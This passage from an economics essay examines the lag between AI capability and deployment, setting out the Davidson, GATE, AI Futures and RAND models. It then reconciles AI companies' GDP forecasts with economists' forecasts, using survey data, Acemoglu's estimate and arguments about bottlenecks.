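The arguments for a short lag apply mainly to work that people do on computers, because physical work also requires someone to build the machines. Patel thinks robotics is mostly a software problem, because people can quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. If he is right, an AI that learned as well as a person might be able to control robots soon after it could do office work. But each extra robot would still need parts, materials and factory time, whereas a company can copy a good AI worker onto any spare chips it has.

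Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million capable robots are at work in 2032 and that doing half of the world's physical work would take 500 million. Getting from one million to 500 million takes about nine doublings. Manufacturers would reach that number in 2041 if they doubled the total every year, or in 2050 if they doubled it every two years. AI could shorten this by designing better robots and factories, but construction and the supply of materials would still take time.

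Many jobs combine the two kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the researcher Karen Levy on truck drivers, who also inspect their vehicles, secure the freight, make repairs and sometimes unload. Automating motorway driving would leave much of this other work to people. Amodei similarly argues that even if AI invented a cure for every disease, companies would have to test and manufacture the drugs, and he notes that getting Covid vaccines to everyone took a year and a half.

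A forecaster who wants one date for the whole economy therefore needs separate lags for office and physical work. By Erdil's figure, jobs that Americans can do from home account for 46% of wages, so if AI took over all of them, it would still be doing less than half of the country's paid work by that measure. Even if AI spreads through offices almost at once, the date for a milestone such as "AI does most paid work" also depends on robots.

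## Putting the lag into a quantitative model

The simplest way to use an estimated lag is to add it to the capability date as a fixed number of years. A more realistic one assumes that firms keep closing part of the gap between what AI could do and what it does:

rate of change of d = k(c − d)

Here c is the feasible share of tasks (the share AI could do), d is the share it does, and k is the adjustment rate. Suppose c jumps from zero to 50% at the start of 2028 and k is 0.2 a year. Deployment at first rises by 10 percentage points a year, because 0.2 × 50 = 10, and then slows as the gap shrinks. After t years,

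d = 50% × (1 − e<sup>−0.2t</sup>)

With k = 0.2 per year, half the gap closes in ln 2 / k, or about 3.5 years, and 90% closes in ln 10 / k, or about 11.5 years. The average wait for a task is 1 / k, or five years, so the table compares this version with a fixed five-year delay.

| Start of year | Share of tasks AI does with no lag | With a five-year delay | With gradual adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
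| 2028 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| 2033 | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 2038 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 2048 | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The choice between gradual adjustment and a fixed delay matters most for milestones defined by a threshold. With gradual adjustment, AI does 25% of all tasks by mid-2031 but does not reach 45% until mid-2039. With the fixed delay, it passes both levels in 2033.

Capability usually rises over several years instead of jumping. If c rises by 5 percentage points a year, d eventually follows the same path five years behind, so a fixed delay describes the lag well. If c doubles every year, d ends up only about 2.2 years behind, but AI is then doing just 22% of what it could. Firms adopt equally quickly in both cases, since k is 0.2 throughout, so a shorter lag in years does not prove that firms have become faster at adopting.

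The equation makes deployment fastest on the first day, whereas an S-shaped curve starts slowly. It also takes c as given, so slow deployment cannot delay capability. The larger models differ mainly in how they handle the effect of deployment on capability.

### Davidson's model: a year of adjustment inside the definition

Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's model of takeoff in 2023. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

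"Readily" means that organisations could profitably do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI can do the task, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power for AI to replace everyone doing the task. The date therefore accounts for cost, chips and up to a year of reorganisation, but it does not depend on anyone actually reorganising. For example, a tax system that an accounting firm could install in nine months counts even if the firm never buys it, but one that would take three years to install does not.

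Davidson calculates the length of takeoff by dividing the gap between the two AIs' training requirements by the yearly growth in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). His best guess is that the second AI takes 10,000 times as much effective computation to train as the first, a gap of four factors of ten. In a simple version, human investment alone covers half a factor of ten a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. Davidson says it would take roughly this long if people used the AI only for demonstrations. Adding more bottlenecks raises the estimate to 12 years. Letting AI do the work it can by then do in chip design, software research and the wider economy cuts it to five years. When he also varies the uncertain inputs, the median is about three years.

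In Davidson's best-guess case, slow deployment could therefore push the capability date from about five years towards 12. The effect depends on where the delay happens. If hospitals are slow to use AI, the economy has somewhat less money for training runs, but if AI companies and chip designers are slow to use it, they lose AI's direct help with their research.

Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing AI and deploying it, which he lists as a limitation. In his personal estimates, he roughly adjusted for both this lag and sudden jumps in capability. For the general economy, his median hardly changed, but his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. Adjusting for the lag lengthens the estimate and adjusting for jumps shortens it, so these figures do not show how much he added for the lag.

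His full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff, how quickly AI's abilities approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, how long AI's effect on the world takes to go from significant to transformative. A fast capability takeoff can lead to a slow impact takeoff if regulators remove barriers gradually over decades.

Impact takeoff can be shorter than capability takeoff if more advanced AI spreads faster. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks arrives in 2030 and takes ten years to spread, and that AI able to do all of them arrives in 2035 and takes six years. Capability takeoff then lasts five years, from 2030 to 2035, but impact takeoff lasts one year, from 2040 to 2041.

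Davidson measures impact partly by how long world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. His estimates of this time leave out many possible delays, but his model includes a shortage of physical capital. With machines, buildings and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. Growth can therefore lag behind capability in his model even though firms adopt AI at once.

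### GATE: costly investment but instant adoption

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the feedback loop between investment and AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research into hardware and software, and other capital such as buildings and machines. More computation allows larger training runs, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more investment.

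GATE slows this loop by making rapid investment expensive. For capital other than computing hardware, the equation is

I<sub>K</sub> = I<sub>k</sub> + a<sub>K</sub>I<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> / (2K)

K is the existing stock of capital, I<sub>k</sub> is the amount the planner adds, I<sub>K</sub> is the cost of that addition, and a<sub>K</sub> sets the strength of the friction. With an illustrative a<sub>K</sub> of two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the normal price, and expanding it by 50% costs 50% more.

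The cost of computing hardware rises more steeply:

I<sub>Q</sub> = Q / (χa<sub>Q</sub>H) × [(a<sub>Q</sub>I<sub>q</sub>H / Q + 1)<sup>χ</sup> − 1]

Q is the existing stock of computing power and H is how much of it a dollar buys. I<sub>q</sub> is the cost of the new hardware at normal prices, and I<sub>Q</sub> is what the planner pays. The exponent χ is above 2, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With invented values of 3 for χ and 1 for a<sub>Q</sub>, adding as much computing power in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as much costs seven times. The planner therefore spreads investment over more years, which makes growth accelerate later and more gradually.

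Labour has no such cost curve. The user chooses between two extremes:

- Workers move at once from automated tasks to the remaining ones. GATE tracks only the total workforce, L(t) = L(0)e<sup>gt</sup>, where g is population growth.
- Workers never move. Each task i keeps its own workforce, L<sub>i</sub>(t) = L<sub>i</sub>(0)e<sup>gt</sup>, so people whose task AI takes over produce nothing else.

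The choice of whether workers stay in automated tasks or move to others affects output because tasks in GATE depend on one another, so the tasks only people can do limit total output. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and supplies practically unlimited labour for them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total labour input doubles when workers stay in their old tasks. It quadruples when they move, because twice as many people then work on the remaining tasks. Epoch AI nonetheless says that the choice usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth.

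None of these costs is an adoption lag. In GATE, AI can work on a task as soon as developers have trained a capable enough system, and the only limit is how much computing power the planner assigns to it. The model leaves out delays such as a firm's legal review or a hospital's wait for a permit. If growth takes off soon after automation begins in a GATE run, that is therefore not evidence that firms will adopt AI quickly.

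Leaving out the lag can also distort GATE's estimate of current capability. Epoch AI sets the share of tasks that AI can already do so that the model's spending on computing, as a share of output, matches actual spending. If actual spending is low because firms are slow to adopt AI they could already use, the capability estimate will be too low.

A user can simulate slow deployment by raising the investment costs or stopping workers from moving. Both changes reduce output, which leaves less to invest and so tends to delay later capabilities as well as growth. Raising the computation needed for automation would be a poor substitute, because it would represent a system that exists but is unused as one that nobody has built.

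An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before AI can do every task. The planner then invests more cautiously until this becomes clearer, much as Amodei does with Anthropic's spending on computing.

### The AI Futures model: milestones inside one company

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, dates events inside AI companies. Its "Automated Coder" arrives when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both milestones describe a preference, so the company does not have to dismiss anybody. They resemble Cotra's parity because they compare losing the AIs with losing the people.

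*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a short version of the calculation for Automated Coder. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20 for Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub> 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

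Uplift depends on both how good the AI is and how programmers use it, so a laboratory whose staff neglected a good tool would reach this milestone later. The full model can also set the threshold from METR's time horizons or from revenue. If the model uses revenue, slow adoption by outside customers could make the estimated date later even if the AI in the laboratory was improving on schedule. In August the three methods gave similar dates.

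In November the group's forecasts moved much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

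Kokotajlo and his co-authors now all expect Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had been less bullish. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update's methods put Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The February date comes from keeping only the simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7, and the mid-2028 date comes from extending a trend in employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.

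These forecasts have moved earlier all year. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then to November 2027 in August. The latest change relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised if that estimate had been anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would hardly delay the 2027 milestone, because it requires only one company to use its own AI. The update describes AI that beats top experts as able to "automate all white-collar work", which a reader might mistake for a forecast that office jobs will disappear before 2028. If such AI arrived at the start of 2028 and k were 0.2, AI would do half of office work by mid-2031 and 90% by mid-2039.

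### RAND's model: technology, deployment and capital as separate gaps

For the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economic blocs, a leader and a follower. AI in the model can fully replace human labour, but each bloc takes time to deploy it. Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology (x), deployment (z), hardware (h) and other capital (κ), measured as differences in logarithms. Without the terms for a temporary head start, the equations are:

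rate of change of Δx = λ<sub>x</sub>Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ρΔx + λ<sub>z</sub>Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

rate of change of Δh = μΔy + λ<sub>h</sub>Δh

rate of change of Δκ = δ(Δy − Δκ)

Here Δ is the gap between the blocs, and y is income per person. Better technology encourages deployment at rate ρ, and deployment improves technology at rate β because developers learn from use. A shortage of hardware holds deployment back at rate τ, and μ sets how much extra income goes into hardware. A gap tends to close by itself when λ is negative and widens by itself when λ is positive.

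The last equation applies when capital adjusts slowly. It has the same form as k(c − d), with k replaced by δ, the rate at which capital wears out. Sytsma uses values of δ from 7% to 12% a year. Part of the income gap comes from the capital gap itself, which lowers the effective rate to 0.7δ. After a sudden gain in technology, capital therefore takes about 8 to 14 years to make half of its adjustment. In a second version of the model, capital adjusts at once.

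Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. With a one-year head start, the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 57% of runs with fast capital and 46% with slow capital. In both versions, the conditions for the blocs to converge held in about 20% of runs. Slow capital therefore postponed the largest gaps but rarely prevented the blocs from diverging. The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not real-world probabilities.

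The estimate of how fast deployment gaps close is based on smartphone adoption, which rose from 10% to 50% in four years. This is weak evidence about AI that replaces workers, because people can buy a phone without reorganising a firm.

The model takes capability as an input, so it has no AGI date that slow deployment could change. Slow deployment can still change the income gap between the two blocs. In one experiment, a policy took effect once the leading bloc was five times richer than the other. It cut the response of deployment to better technology by a fifth and learning from deployment by a tenth, and made deployment gaps close slightly faster. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold income gap, the policy prevented it in under 1% of those where technology improved itself and in 14.5% of the others. An equal slowdown in both blocs might not affect the results at all,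 because the equations contain only the differences between them.

### How deployment feeds back into capability

Deployment can speed up capability in two ways. Customers' payments buy chips for the next training run, and their use of AI shows developers what to fix, as accountants' corrections did for Tax AI. In Sytsma's model, learning from use can be enough to make a lead grow even when technology gaps would otherwise close. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

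βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year by themselves, so that the right-hand side is 0.04. If β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.06 and the lead grows. If new licensing laws halve ρ, the left-hand side falls to 0.03 and the lead shrinks. In the simulations, this mechanism alone accounted for only two of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, partly because growing deployment soon ran into hardware limits. Sytsma let both β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because there is no precedent from which to estimate them.

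Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that deployment can also slow capability. He compares AI development to a system that regulates itself, because the faster AI improves and spreads, the more friction it creates. He describes three kinds of friction. A company with a fast-growing product needs more lawyers, marketers and managers, who may weaken its research culture. Its supply of chips was set by decisions made years earlier, so using more chips to serve customers leaves fewer for research. Sudden change also provokes a stronger political backlash than gradual change, as the rapid mechanization of weaving did compared with the slower mechanization of farming.

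Leicht doubts that developers could escape this friction by keeping their best systems private, because they will soon be asking for investments worth a sizeable part of a large country's GDP, and investors will want to see real-world results first.

His points about chips and investors pull in opposite directions. If customers are slow to adopt AI, a company has more chips left for research now but less money to buy chips later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts with 100 units of computing power, and that each unit serving customers earns enough to buy three more for the following year. With fast adoption, 60% of its computing power serves customers, and with slow adoption 30% does. Research gets the rest:

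| Year | Computing power for research, fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 112 | 133 |
| 3 | 314 | 253 |

Slow adoption helps research for two years and holds it back from the third year on. It would therefore do little to delay a milestone expected in 2027, and might even bring it forward, but it could delay one expected in 2035. If investors cut funding as soon as sales disappoint, research suffers earlier.

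Leicht doubted that AI-assisted research would speed up development enough to escape the friction, though he conceded that his argument might not persuade people who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which came later, is evidence against his doubt. His political argument is harder to test. The unease that polls found in the United States has not yet stopped developers from speeding up. None of the four models predicts a political reaction, and the AI Futures forecasts explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

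### Checks before using a model's date

A zero lag is a finding only if the model could have produced a different result. That requires a setting that controls how quickly firms adopt AI, and the setting's value should be based on data. GATE has no such setting, so its instant adoption is an assumption, however detailed the rest of the model is.

The lag to add to a model's date depends on what the date already includes. A lag measured from the first laboratory demonstration is too long to add to Davidson's date, because "readily" already covers cost and a manageable amount of reorganisation. A forecaster using the AI Futures dates has to add all the time that other firms need to obtain and adopt the technology.

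One way to test a model for feedback from deployment to capability is to halve its deployment rate, if that is adjustable, and run it again. If growth comes later but capability does not, the model has no such feedback. If both come later, it is useful to identify whether the cause is lower revenue, less learning from use or less help with AI research, since a real delay might affect only one of these.

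If a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, the reader also has to multiply it by the chance that none happens. For example, a 60% forecast of Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027 falls to 42% if the reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out for that year.

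## Reconciling AI companies' forecasts with economists' forecasts

In October 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, expects far less. Its *By the Numbers* (2026) projects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% a year from then until 2036. In its main report, CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts CBO's allowance for AI at only 0.1 percentage points.

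The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote several forecasts from the AI industry and suggest a rate of their own:

| Forecaster | Growth per year | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher (2026) | 100% | Advice to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) | 30% or more | Could happen in the decade ahead |
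| Dario Amodei (February 2026) | 10–15% | AI could push growth this high |
| Jack Clark (October 2026) | About 9% from 2027 to 2030 | Could happen under "singularity-like conditions" |
| Moll and Imas (September 2026) | 4–5% over the next 10–15 years | A reasonable baseline |
| US administration (early 2026) | 3.0% | Expectation |
| CBO (February 2026) | 1.8% from 2027 to 2036 | Projection |

Clark gave a level of GDP, and the 9% growth rate is calculated from it. His figure matches the "extreme" scenario, the highest of three in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. In the lowest scenario, GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. That is 1.6% more than without AI, which implies a baseline of about $33.6 trillion. The extreme scenario adds 32% to that, which gives $44 trillion. If the economy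 would otherwise grow by 2% a year and the whole gap opens between 2027 and 2030, growth averages about 9% a year. Mathrubhumi gives 15% a year for the same scenario, which must be the rate near the end of the period.

Part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table exists because the CBO describes the path it expects, while Clark and Amodei describe what could happen. Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth could accept both statements, and their average forecast would be 2.7%.

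### Splitting the gap into four parts

What remains can come from four places: the capability each side expects, how widely people use it, how much extra output that use brings, and how much of the extra output GDP records. In rough form,

gain in GDP = c × u × g × m

Here c is the share of the economy's work that AI could do by a given date, and u is the share of that work for which people use it. The extra output per unit of work done with AI is g, and m is the fraction of it that appears in GDP. To compare two forecasts:

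1. Convert both to a percentage gain in GDP by the same year, against the same baseline, and note any conditions.
2. Find out what each forecaster thinks AI will be able to do by then (c).
3. Find the share of working hours or tasks in which each expects people to use it (c × u).
4. Divide each forecaster's gain by that share to get g, assuming for the moment that GDP records everything.
5. Ask whether either forecaster expects large benefits outside GDP.
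6. Divide one forecaster's figures by the other's. The largest ratio marks the main disagreement.

Because the four parts multiply, moderate differences in each produce a very large difference in the expected gain. A forecaster who is twice as optimistic about each part expects a gain 16 times as large.

### A survey that holds capability fixed

Most published forecasts do not give enough detail to reconcile AI companies' forecasts with economists'. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities does, because it asked people for economic forecasts under stated levels of AI capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026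 and took respondents about eight hours to complete.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. Under the descriptions' feasibility clause, an ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary. The last two rows give the economists' answers.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | Beats every human freelancer |
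| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely has new ideas | Makes fast, incremental advances in laboratories | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Organisation | Handles errands of up to an hour | Runs projects lasting several days | Manages a company as well as a very good chief executive |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home at human speed | Do housework anywhere, faster than most people |
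| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Median growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

So the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. That is almost the same as the AI experts' 62%, and a little above the public's 59% and the superforecasters' 55%. The groups' overall growth forecasts were close too, and differed mainly over what rapid progress would do by mid-century:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
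|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification and the personal computer. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has. But they were uncertain. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%.

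Slow diffusion cannot fully explain the gap between the forecasts. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, two decades after machines had overtaken people at most tasks, yet they forecast growth of only 3.5%. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make the 2050 economy about 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, while Anthropic's extreme scenario has a larger gain by 2030.

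The survey has weaknesses. Its 2030 growth question covered the years up to the start of 2030, but the scenarios described the end of 2030, so the 3.3% forecast mostly covers years before the AI in the rapid scenario has to exist. The 2045–2049 question does not have this problem. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The survey showed respondents a graph of past growth beside each question, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have pulled answers towards the historical average.

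### The economists' rapid scenario and Anthropic's extreme one

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the share of tasks for which people use AI in each of Anthropic's scenarios, which makes it possible to apply the procedure.

| Part | Economists, rapid scenario | Anthropic, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability by 2030 | Better than people at most mental and physical tasks | Better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work |
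| Deployment by 2030 | 24% of working hours, against 8% in the slow scenario | Nearly a third of tasks |
| Gain in GDP by 2030 | 6.5% more than in the slow scenario | 32% more than without AI |
| Gain per percentage point of deployment | 0.4 points | 1 point |

Anthropic's forecast gain in output is about five times as large as the economists', even though the economists' AI is, if anything, more capable, because it includes robots. Anthropic's forecast has twice as much deployment (32 points against 16) and 2.5 times as much output from each point of deployment. The comparison is rough because one forecast measures hours assisted by AI and the other measures tasks done with it, so part of the 2.5-fold difference may really be a difference in deployment.

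In Anthropic's "modest" scenario, AI is used for 4% of tasks and adds 1.6% to GDP, or 0.4 points for each point of deployment, the same ratio as in the economists' forecast. In the "substantial" scenario, AI is used for 12% of tasks and adds 8.3%, or 0.7 points for each point of deployment. The economists therefore expect very capable AI to be about as productive per hour of use as Anthropic expects of mediocre AI.

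### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham published a review of growth forecasts that offered a different explanation. He wrote, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, many economists who forecast small effects assume that AI will not improve much further, while people at AI companies assume that it will soon do nearly everything. Published estimates offer some support for this view. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts a forecast by Daron Acemoglu of MIT that AI will raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year. Acemoglu was estimating the effects of AI much like today's, while Korinek was estimating the effects of AGI.

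Karger and colleagues tested the idea by splitting up the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread. Outcomes can differ between capability scenarios or within one. In both cases the spread can come from one person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people. For growth to 2030 the shares are:

| | Each forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
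|---|---|---|
| Between scenarios (capability) | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Within a scenario (effects) | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Nearly four-fifths of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what a given level of AI would do. Disagreement about AI capability accounts for only 0.3 of the 16.4 points that come from disagreement between economists, or about 2%.

That 2% is too low, because the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts their disagreement as being about effects. A quarter of the economists put the probability of slow progress at or below 17% and a quarter put it at or above 60%, but their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, counting this disagreement under capability would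 move about 2 of the 16 points from effects to capability. Capability would then account for around 15% of the disagreement, and effects would still be the larger part. Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems for the same scenario, a limitation that Karger and colleagues acknowledge.

Both diagnoses can be true, because each describes a different group of people. The table combines two views of how likely rapid progress is with two views of what effect it would have. It uses 12.5%, the middle of Amodei's range, and the economists' 2.3% for growth without rapid progress.

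| | 14% chance of rapid progress | Certain of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress brings 3.3% growth | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Rapid progress brings 12.5% growth | 3.8% | 12.5% |

An economist in the top left corner who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by less than a percentage point. If they instead accepted Amodei's view of the effects but kept their own view of the technology, their forecast would rise by 1.3 percentage points. It would reach double digits only if they changed their mind about both. Views about capability have little effect on growth forecasts in the top row, as Karger and colleagues found, but determine them almost entirely in the bottom row, as Cunningham said.

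Agreement about the technology would therefore not end the dispute. Moll and Imas think that a "capabilities explosion" has already begun, yet they call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. But people may also tick a box marked "rapid" without thinking through what it describes. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he really asked himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can, and concluded that "things would go bananas".

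### Acemoglu's estimate with a company leader's inputs

Acemoglu (2024) argued that neither theory nor data supported the large productivity gains that banks and consultants were forecasting. His calculation multiplies three numbers, which Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* sets out. AI can affect about a fifth of the economy's tasks. For about a quarter of those, using it will be profitable within ten years. The saving on each such task comes to about 14% of its cost. In round numbers,

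20% × 25% × 14% = 0.7%

This is the rise in total factor productivity over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

A company leader would dispute every input. Suppose AI can do all the work people do from home, and firms use it for 70% of that work. Work done from home earns 46% of US wages by the estimate Erdil used, so AI would do 32% of the economy's work, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Suppose also that AI costs a tenth as much as a worker. Since wages are about 60% of costs, the saving on the work AI does would be 0.9 × 60%, or 54%.

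| Inputs changed | Tasks affected | Share of them using AI | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 20% | 25% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Capability only | 46% | 25% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Deployment only | 20% | 70% | 14% | 2.0% |
| Saving only | 20% | 25% | 54% | 2.7% |
| All three | 46% | 70% | 54% | 17% |

No single change raises the estimate much, but together they multiply it by 25. Acemoglu's inputs already look low, because the executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in three years, twice his estimate for ten years.

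Even the last row falls short of the growth Amodei described. Spread over five years, a 17% gain adds a little over 3 points to annual growth, for a total of around 5%. The formula understates large changes because it is suited to small ones, but correcting for this would not raise growth to 10%. Forecasts of double-digit growth depend on effects the calculation leaves out, such as AI speeding up research or profits paying for ever more machines.

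Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce such growth once machines replace labour. They list five conditions that would all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
- Customers can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

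If each condition had an independent 60% chance, all five would hold only 8% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the conditions are not independent. AI that can automate research can probably automate much else. Anthropic's model assumes the third condition. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from supply alone, although unemployment reaches nearly 12% in the extreme scenario and people without jobs buy less.

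Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports odds of four to one against 15% growth. At those odds, betting on 15% growth makes sense only for someone who thinks its probability is above 20%.

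### Bottlenecks

A second reason capable AI might add little to output is that the tasks it does not speed up limit the pace of everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces one version of this idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Some parts of a car could survive 300 miles an hour, but the weakest part limits how fast the car can go.

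The effect depends on how easily people can replace one kind of output with another. If they can do so only to a limited degree (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and AI speeds up a share s of the economy by a factor a, total output is multiplied by

1 / (s / a + 1 − s)

If AI speeds up a third of the economy, the results are:

| Speed-up in the automated third | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 times |
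| 10 times | 1.43 times |
| 100 times | 1.49 times |
| Unlimited | 1.50 times |

Going from 10 times to 100 times would be a huge technical advance, but it would add only about 4% to output. Conversable Economist gives the example of AI making all software free. If software is 2% of the economy, output would rise by about 2%. The change would transform the working lives of people at software companies, and Moll and Imas suspect that this is why people in the industry overestimate the effect on the rest of the economy.

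In a talk summarised in Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones of Stanford asked whether bottlenecks would sharply limit any acceleration over the next two decades. He has since worked with Korinek and others on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic paper behind the three scenarios. In its extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay for other work grows faster than it otherwise would. A bottleneck should affect wages this way, because the work that AI cannot do becomes relatively scarce.

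Jobs also shift towards the other occupations in that scenario, which loosens the bottleneck, as in GATE. In the example above, if everyone from the automated third moved into the remaining work and was equally productive there, the limit would rise from 1.5 times to 2.25 times. Reaching the higher limit in ten years would add more than 8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with about 4 for the lower one. The forecast therefore depends more on how quickly office workers can become nurses or electricians than on whether AI is 10 or 100 times faster than people.

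Either way, growth returns to its old rate once the economy reaches the limit, unless AI takes over more kinds of work. The main objection to the bottleneck argument is that AI may do this. If robots follow office AI within a few years, the share s keeps rising and the limit rises with it. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that adding extra bottlenecks to the GATE model slowed growth less than the researchers expected. They think high confidence that explosive growth is impossible is unjustified, and so is near-certainty that it will happen. However, GATE assumes that people adopt AI immediately, so this result doesn't account for delays in deployment.

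### Gains that GDP misses

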